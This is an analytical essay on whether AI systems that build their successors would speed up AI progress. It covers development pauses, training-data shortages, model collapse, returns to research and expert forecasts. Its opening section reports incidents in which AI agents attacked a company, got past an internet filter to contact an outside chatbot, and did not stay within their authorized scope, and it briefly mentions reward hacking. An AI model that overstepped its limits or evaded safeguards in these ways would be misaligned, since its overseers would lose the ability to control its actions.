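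The time between generations depends more on when a model is approved for internal use than on when it is released publicly, because a company can use a new model to develop its successor long before customers see it. Delaying a launch may therefore leave that time unchanged, but halting internal use or training lengthens it. Both kinds of delay occurred in 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of risk. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement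 learning run remained paused until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reports followed three days later that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the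 model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The interruption to releases was short. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two to three months later. Some of the paused work had probably resumed by then, since preparing an agent for release involves testing it with tools. The version numbers suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is the same network with more post-training, but they don't establish this. The interval between releases also doesn't show how long OpenAI took to get from a model doing research to a successor that benefited from it.

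A two-week pause adds about 4 per cent to a 12-month generation, but about 14 per cent to a 3.2-month one. If incidents become more frequent as development speeds up, and companies keep stopping to investigate them, pauses will take up a growing share of development time. Companies could avoid that by building safeguards before they need them, or by stopping less often.

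## Whether the training data runs out

Models learn from what people have written and from the results of trying things in the real world. AI systems that did research a hundred times as fast as people could write a hundred times as much code, but they could not make people publish more text or make a drug trial finish sooner. If each successor needs more of either kind of data than the last, a shortage could slow progress from one generation to the next, even when a developer has plenty of chips and short training runs.

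### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that AI developers would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2024. The paper's 2024 revision moved the date to 2028, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from 2026 to 2032.

The revised estimate starts from Google's index, which held about 250 billion web pages with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, that comes to about 510 trillion tokens. Developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text without making their models worse, but they can train on the same text several times. With both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold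 a year.

The 2022 forecast of when training data would run out was too early because it undervalued ordinary web pages. It assumed that books, scientific papers and similar collections made up about half of the high-quality text. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can train a model better than such collections, which raised the estimated supply fivefold. Other work showed that models can be trained on the same text repeatedly with little harm, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold. The supply of usable text therefore depends on training methods as well as on how much people write.

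The training sets that developers have disclosed since then are far below 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, according to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If the largest sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026, so these developers have fallen behind the trend. But OpenAI and Google did not disclose the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and larger sets may well exist. If DeepSeek's training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from now on, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028, so the revised forecast could still be right.

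Nobody can quickly enlarge the stock of human-written text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Training on private messages and closed social media platforms might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy.

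Developers can also get more out of the text they have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited the training text to 200 million tokens but put no limit on computation. By training larger networks and combining the predictions of several, it reached a loss that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. If the same gain were possible with 300 trillion tokens, which is 1.5 million times as much text, it would make up for a little under two years of growth in training sets. More computation cannot lower the loss indefinitely, though. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes a data-bound regime, in which the loss approaches a limit as training on a fixed body of text continues.

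### When models learn from models

AI models can easily generate enough text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which would come to 36.5 trillion in a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this is close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

The worry about using this text is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. Models gradually get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that one symptom is the loss of rare content, because generated text contains less of it than the original text.

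The simplest case needs no language model. Take a normal distribution with variance 1, draw 100 numbers from it, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. Then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, fit again, and so on. The fitted variance is

s² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the n numbers. A sample lies closer to its own average than to the true centre, so s² comes out too small. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of the original.

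Most runs do worse than this, because a few lucky ones pull up the average. The median variance after 100 generations is about 13 per cent. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would correct the average, but the median would still fall to about 36 per cent because random losses compound.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates this process and a variant in which each sample either has a certain feature or lacks it. The variant shows how a model can lose a fact entirely. If one text in 200 mentions the fact, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of 100 sampled texts does. If none does, the next model gives the fact a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

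Real training sets are far larger than 100 samples, which slows the decay. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01 per cent over 100 generations. Common patterns of language are therefore fairly safe. Obscure facts are more at risk, because each may appear only a few times even in a training set of trillions of tokens.

The collapse depends on throwing away the earlier data. The table shows the same example with some of the original data kept.

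| What each generation trains on | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the previous model | 37% |
| 90 samples from the previous model and 10 new ones from the original distribution | about 95% |
| All earlier samples, plus 100 from the previous model | 98% |

In the last row, the newest samples are a smaller share of the data at each fit. The kth fit reduces the expected variance by a fraction 1/(100k²). Because 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, the total loss never exceeds 1.64 per cent. By the hundredth fit, the original samples are 1 per cent of the data.

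Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in which mixing human and generated data reduced the problem. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a harder arrangement. It divides a human dataset into equal parts and gives each generation one new part plus the earlier parts as previous models have rewritten them, so the oldest material has passed through the most models. Training with a loss that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently reduced the collapse in versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 without harming their overall performance.

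Keeping all earlier data makes the training set grow with every generation, so it takes more computation to process. A developer that instead wants a steady supply of new human text has to tell it from AI text, which is getting harder on the open web. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of collapse. Developers do use synthetic text that they have chosen themselves, as the K2 Team did. The training data in *Motif 3* (2026) also includes synthetic question-and-answer pairs.

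None of this makes a successor better than its predecessor. In the example, even the best method only preserves the variance of the original distribution. To improve, the successor needs information from another source.

### Where an answer is cheap to check

A program that checks answers can supply information the teacher model lacks, so a student trained only on the teacher's answers that pass the check can surpass the teacher. If a model can also write the problems, it no longer needs people for the problems or the answers.

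Some problems are much easier to set than to solve. A model can multiply two large prime numbers and ask its successor to find the factors. Multiplying the factors shows whether the answer is right. The model can also delete a function from a working program, ask its successor for a replacement, and run the program's tests. R1-Zero learned from checks like these on problems that people had written. The model in *Absolute Zero* also learns from such checks, but it sets its own problems.

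In other fields, an AI system's work takes a long time to check or has to be judged by people. An AI system may propose a drug to slow ageing, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) points out that finding out whether people who take it live longer could take 60 years. No program can check whether a lawyer's advice reassured a client, and an AI judge can only estimate it.

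AI research contains both kinds of task. Timing a new kernel takes seconds, but testing a new design in a full-sized model may take months, and it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that a lack of training data will slow an intelligence explosion. Much of what AI researchers and chip engineers know has never been written down, and some of the missing data would have to come from studies that nobody has run. He expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and working out how to use it would take even longer.

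Davidson replies that AI researchers could find a way of learning that needs far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed to train its cars. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, though a network trained on chess cannot play Go. If AI found an equally general algorithm that learned as efficiently as people, a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience in a job.

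The comparison with AlphaZero is weaker than it looks, because both games provide as much feedback as a computer can generate. An algorithm that does well with plentiful feedback may not be the best when feedback is scarce. People are a better example, since they can learn medicine or string theory with brains that evolved for neither. Their example shows that such an algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show how long AI researchers would take to find one. Until they do, the recordings Forethought describes would be much less useful.

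### Building places to practise

For now, developers make up for slow feedback with training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace with a task, the tools for it and some way to score the result. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes models practising in near-perfect copies of browsers, file systems and websites such as Amazon and Airbnb. An agent can practise booking holidays in such a copy many times without involving real hosts.

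According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. This is still far less than they spend on computing power, so they could afford much more. But they may not find enough experts to produce more data. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. The work requires people skilled at attacking AI systems, and the supply of them is limited. If his company expanded too quickly, he says, it would "just produce slop".

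AI models can build environments too, and they could build many at once. The quality of these environments depends on sound scoring, because flawed scoring encourages reward hacking, and on how closely the simulation resembles the real work. Sceptics told Transformer that current models do not understand messy workplaces well enough to imitate them, and will not until they have learned from data about those workplaces. The problem is smaller for AI research than for most work, because the AI company is the workplace. Its staff can see where an agent fails and build an environment for that weakness.

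A harder problem appears once models outperform the people they learn from. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Developers can approach this ceiling by hiring better experts or filtering out worse text. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to demonstrate financial modelling, and the start-up Mechanize turns existing software into tasks by asking models to rebuild it. Neither method works for a skill no person has, or for software better than any that exists.

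Developers can get past this limit where answers can be checked, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Elsewhere, a model could work on a problem for far longer than a person would, and its successor could be trained on the result. Both methods use computation that developers could otherwise use for experiments.

There would also be little training data about new methods. Today's models learned about the transformer from the paper that introduced it and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If AI systems replaced the transformer with something better, their successors would have only a few reports to learn from. The AI systems could write the missing tutorials, but Forethought acknowledges that models often learn less well from synthetic text than from human text. It expects that AI systems that match people on current methods may fall behind them again for a while on methods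 that AI has invented.

### Better algorithms or better data

How much a data shortage would matter depends on what has driven progress so far. Forecasts of the loop usually extrapolate algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the computation needed for a given level of capability. If most of that progress came from better data, it might slow when human data runs short, however many AI researchers there are.

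Millidge thinks most of the improvement in language models came from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger and better-chosen training set, which includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to compare models. He admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data makes more difference.

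*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined seven published ways of building and training a model, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven collections of text from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The measured gain from using both was about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year for six years), less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give, so they seem to overlap considerably.

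Pretraining the largest K2 model took about 200,000 times as much computation as the experiment. Small networks have little capacity to spare for useless text, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that some design improvements help only at large scale. Some exist mainly to keep large runs from failing. The article therefore probably overstates the importance of data for frontier models.

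Most of the newer collections were also better selections from the same archive of the web. That source of progress must eventually run out, because filtering can improve a fixed archive only so much. Until then, AI might speed up the progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could test many filters by training small models on the filtered data.

Against Millidge, Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting". In the usual formula for the loss of a network with N weights and D tokens of text, such progress appears as a multiplier h:

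L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/(hD)ᵝ

E, a, b, α and β are constants. If h doubles, a network learns as much from 10 trillion tokens as it used to from 20 trillion. If h keeps rising 2.4-fold a year, it can entirely replace the past growth of training sets, so the stock of text does not need to grow.

The two views are less opposed than they seem, because h rises whether a network learns more from the same text or the same number of tokens contains better text. Past models usually differed in both ways, so a statistical fit to their results may not separate the two effects. If the collection of text is fixed, progress can continue only by learning more from it. Forethought accepts that data quality may account for a large part of the measured gains, and that forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including its own, have been too aggressive if data quality becomes harder to improve.

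Forethought nevertheless expects the loop to keep accelerating, because losing the supply of human expertise would make every later generation harder to produce by about the same factor. In the earlier invented example, the first generation took 12 months and each one after it took 20 per cent less time than the last. If a lack of data made every generation take 50 per cent longer, the times would still shrink, from 18 months to 14.4, then 11.5 and so on. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

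This reasoning holds only if the handicap stays roughly constant. If good data became 25 per cent harder to produce with each generation, that would cancel the 20 per cent reduction (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the generations would stop getting shorter. The handicap could grow like this if answers became harder to check as the tasks became more advanced, or it could shrink if each generation were better at writing environments for the next.

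Those who expect that data won't be a major obstacle would have to show that new methods keep improving large models when the collection of human text stays fixed and experts add nothing to it, and that models trained in AI-built environments improve at tasks those environments leave out. Those who expect a bottleneck would have to show that the gains largely disappear under the same conditions, and that models still learn less from AI-made data than from human data, even as the models producing it improve. The test from Patel's website covered only small models on public collections, with no synthetic text made for the purpose, so both sides can still cite its result as support.

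## Whether the feedback is strong enough to speed itself up

Shortages of computing power, time or data can slow a loop in which AI builds AI. The loop could also slow without them, because research tends to get harder once the easier ideas are gone. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, even if AI could do everything human researchers do at the same cost. For an explosion to happen, each improvement in AI would still have to speed research up by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

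### When ideas get harder to find

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that many researchers now apply to AI. Ord gives its central equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, here the algorithmic efficiency of AI, and dA/dt is the speed at which researchers add to it. L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.7 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 38 per cent.

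Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily. This equation implies that if an AI company replaced its whole staff with a fixed number of AI researchers, its progress would still slow down, even though its research would be fully automated.

But the number of AI researchers need not stay fixed. When AI becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of it. If K is the computing power that runs AI researchers, L equals K × A, and the equation becomes

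dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The new exponent, 1 + λ − β, is the r used earlier to measure the strength of the feedback. It is above 1 only if λ is larger than β, which means that extra researchers speed up progress more than the loss of easy ideas slows it down.

Progress can be extremely fast even if λ is smaller than β. In Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose the number rises 1,000-fold, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, and nothing else limits research. Progress immediately becomes 32 times as fast, then starts to slow, with each doubling of efficiency taking 15 per cent longer than the one before. Yet if efficiency had been tripling every year, it would now rise a thousandfold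 in about five months, compared with more than six years at the old pace. Progress would take about four and a half years to slow to its old speed.

### What past software progress suggests

Nobody can easily measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is enough to tell whether the loop would accelerate. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growing number of researchers must exactly make up for the growing difficulty. It follows that

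λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Economists call this ratio the return to research. If the number of researchers in a field grows by 20 per cent a year and the efficiency of its software by 30 per cent, the return is 1.4 (ln 1.3 / ln 1.2). If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, a return above 1 means that progress would keep speeding up.

Eth and Davidson made this comparison with data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. In their model, the first AI systems to automate research fully could therefore lead to far more advanced ones within months on the same chips.

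But the estimate Davidson used for retraining implies that λ exceeds β by only 0.2, because software must double in efficiency five times before the pace doubles. His range of two to more than ten doublings implies a difference of anywhere from 0.5 to less than 0.1. If the estimate of either exponent is off by that much, progress could slow down instead of speeding up.

The data are also poor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who estimated returns for several kinds of software. They found few detailed records of software progress over time, partly because it is hard to determine how much computation older programs needed. The chess engine Stockfish is an exception, but its history may be a poor guide because a chess engine takes far fewer resources to test than a frontier model. The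 two studies also don't provide independent evidence, since Eth and Davidson relied heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, as Davidson and Thomas Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025).

Counting only researchers can also overstate the return to research, because computing power for experiments grew as well. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. The return to research is then 1.6. If researchers account for only a third of research effort, and computing power that grows 3.3-fold a year accounts for the rest, the return falls to 1.07. With a fixed stock of chips, only the researchers' share of the effort could grow, so the feedback would be about a third as strong, far too weak for acceleration. Davidson would answer that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, which would restore most of the lost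 feedback. Whether past software progress suggests acceleration therefore depends largely on whether computing power limits research.

### A threshold for the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that researchers could check against current data. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. The loop then has three links, each with its own elasticity:

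- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is above 1. To quantify this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

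For the first link, they assume algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume research effort also triples, because the leading laboratories' staff and the stock of chips have both grown about that fast. The return to research is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

For the third link, they compare the scores of many models with the computation used to train them, and get an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that doubling the training computation adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) to a model's score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as much, and that this holds at every level of capability.

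There is almost no data on the second link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each one-point gain on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. That increase would eventually make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which would add another point. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

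Several inputs are uncertain enough to change this threshold a lot, as the table shows. The 3.5-fold and 10-fold figures are published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for all of AI development, whereas their own figure covers only pretraining. The share of spending in the last row is invented.

| Assumption changed | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
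| None | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 13% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Research effort only doubles each year | 1.6 | 10% |
| AI labour takes 10% of spending and grows 100-fold a year | 0.8 | 20% |

But tenfold annual growth in efficiency would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points for each unit of log efficiency, it would add 15 points a year even if training runs stayed the same size. Claude's score rose only 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8, more than a year later, even though computing power was also growing.

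Gundlach and colleagues found that some new methods bring large gains only in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms and more computation are not interchangeable, and the elasticity for algorithms could be quite different from 6.5.

### How much more productive researchers have become

To estimate the actual strength of the second link, Cunningham and colleagues compare those 16 points with the rise in engineers' productivity over the same period. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. For the end of the period, they use a survey in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold.

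At that strength, a one-point gain from some other source would lead to about 0.56 further points (0.087 × 6.5, using logarithms), then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. The loop would more than double the effect of any outside improvement, but each round would add less than the one before.

The calculation probably overstates the average effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also a figure for engineers, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour is a third of the total, a fourfold rise in its productivity increases research effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. Other surveys found smaller gains. In one METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. Mythos Preview is also a different model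 from Opus 4.8, so 16 points may not be the right distance for the survey behind the fourfold figure.

Measures of AI's effect get smaller the more directly they measure progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The engineers rated themselves 4 times as productive. In METR's review that autumn, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and not all of the increase was due to AI. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if AI writes code much faster but the rest of the work takes nearly as long as before. It also fits METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers thought AI was saving them time while it was slowing them down.

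Research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the 15 per cent threshold over all 16 points. The only reported figure of that size is 12-fold, the average self-rating from Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model. METR's estimates of the actual pace don't support a figure close to that.

An average over 16 points is a poor guide to the most recent ones, though. If AI had brought no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent rise would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the link is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Mythos Preview did better than people 64 per cent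 of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd likewise credits AI with a clear rise in how much researchers at AI companies get done, but he doubts that the rise is big enough to set off a major acceleration. He thinks the clearest sign of one would be an upward bend in benchmark results. Epoch AI found such a bend in its index, but it dates from early 2024. That was about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so coding agents cannot explain it.

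A randomized trial could measure more directly how much gains in AI capability help research. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous model, rather than no AI, then compare how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial of this kind because existing studies don't report how much each additional point of capability helps.

The threshold also leaves out economic feedback. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next model more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so the total could be above 1 even if the software loop alone is not. With the software loop at 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.44. Nobody has estimated their strength, partly because investors still fund most of the laboratories' spending.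 This kind of acceleration would also rely on new chips, so it would not be self-sustaining.

### Gain, difficulty and delay

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. His condition resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which determines whether each infected person infects more or fewer than one other. For AI research, he defines it as

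R = χa/σ

Here the gain a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of this gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the successor. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly further improvement becomes harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation to the next.

Jones's equation is the special case in which capability is the logarithm of A. The gain that reaches the successor is then λ and the hardening rate is β, so R is λ/β, which is again the return to research. Burtsev's fraction χ accounts for a loss that the productivity surveys don't measure. An AI system may write a lot of research code, but little of the gain reaches the next model if people reject its results, as the original authors did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

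More staff or money does not change R in the basic version of this model. A company that doubles its research budget makes progress faster but also uses up the easy ideas faster, and the two effects cancel. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that R is above 1, and progress may look ordinary for some time after R passes 1.

Burtsev also includes a delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research. However fast the research is, the effect cannot grow at a rate higher than ln R / τ. With a delay of six months, the effect takes at least six months to double if R is 2, and at least 23 months if R is 1.2. Halving the delay would halve both times. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold contains no delay, so it shows whether progress would accelerate but not how soon anyone would notice.

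Burtsev simulates how different gains would affect progress towards a fixed ceiling, with a delay of six months. In the simulation, research gets harder as progress nears the ceiling. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. The table gives his results, along with the highest value of R his formula produces in each case.

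| Gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback that never becomes strong enough to speed itself up brings superintelligence about 22 years closer. Stronger feedback affects the later stage most, because its effects have had more time to compound by then. In every case, R eventually falls below 1 as progress nears the ceiling, so the acceleration is temporary unless a new kind of AI raises the ceiling.

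Burtsev chose the gains to illustrate different outcomes, and no measurements of them exist, so none of these dates is a forecast. He set the 24 years without feedback to match surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050. Those experts may already have allowed for AI speeding up research, in which case the model counts part of the effect twice.

His extension to several companies may matter more for interpreting the data. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods, tools and departing staff. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because the combined R is 1.1. Measuring only inside Anthropic could miss an acceleration across the industry. A company that keeps its methods secret may also slow the industry down while protecting its own lead.

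### Becoming better only at building AI

The discussion so far has used a single number for capability, but AI might become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at medicine, law or management. Cunningham and colleagues call ability at improving AI narrow and ability at other work broad. Only narrow ability has to feed back into research for the loop to accelerate. For broad ability to accelerate too, better algorithms would have to keep raising it. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency added less to broad ability than the one before, AI research could speed up dramatically with little effect on the economy.

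They expect a narrow acceleration to come first, because AI research includes many tasks that a program can check, as do mathematics, software and games. AI systems might then solve long-standing mathematical problems quickly while progress stayed slow in work that is harder to check.

A narrow acceleration may also run out on its own. If AI can improve only one part of a training run, the other parts limit the total saving, as they did with AlphaEvolve's kernel. Progress also stalls if the part AI can improve is already near its limit. A kernel that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call accelerations that run out in this way growth spurts. During a growth spurt, every measure of the loop might be above the threshold, so measurements taken then would not show whether the acceleration would last.

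In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common inference that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated. He observes that AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If AI systems optimize whatever researchers can score, the scores may rise much faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure.

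Narrow ability might still lead to broad ability, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while in use. Such a method would help in almost every field. The narrow case is therefore more convincing if AI keeps making many small optimizations than if it starts to make discoveries about learning itself.

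### What people expect

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models are now central to building their successors, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, for three reasons. First, agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He estimates more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Second, each added agent helps less. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and many copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions. Third, companies will keep arguing over who gets the chips, and people will make those decisions.

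Some evidence supports his second reason. In July 2026 METR compared the cost of using human labour and AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Contributors to the project estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents were much cheaper at first, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and a co-author suggest that the agents quickly use up the improvements they are able to find. However, the agents' results came from a single run, and a better model might find more improvements.

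Lambert's argument is weaker where it depends on people supervising the agents, since AI systems might learn to direct one another. He expects them to run into the same difficulty as people but offers little evidence. His prediction of linear progress also depends on the scale used to measure capability. A steady rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks linear, but it is exponential in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, where capability is the exponential of the index.

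Gary Marcus made a similar objection after Anthropic published its figures on AI-written code, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He argued that the company had shown only that people can now write code faster, and that general intelligence will need new ideas. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable", though it could come before most institutions are ready. Marcus and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether faster coding leads to new ideas. It should to the extent that a lack of programming time has kept researchers from testing their ideas, but it would not help much if they were short of good ideas or chips.

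Davidson and Houlden expect a large acceleration if AI fully automates research. In their Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20 per cent. They get these figures by combining the return to research with guesses about how much full automation would speed up research at first and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. In a discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the limits were far more uncertain than the model allowed, and that a wider range for them would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. A wider range for the return to research would also raise the estimated chance that progress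 fizzles out.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence for acceleration, but Clark's prediction is only about automation. He could be right even if λ were smaller than β and each later generation took more work than the one before.

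In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective training compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave it 8 per cent. These forecasts are more than a year old and came before most of the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff have reported. They also concern the total growth rate, so a large increase in spending on chips could triple it without any feedback from AI.
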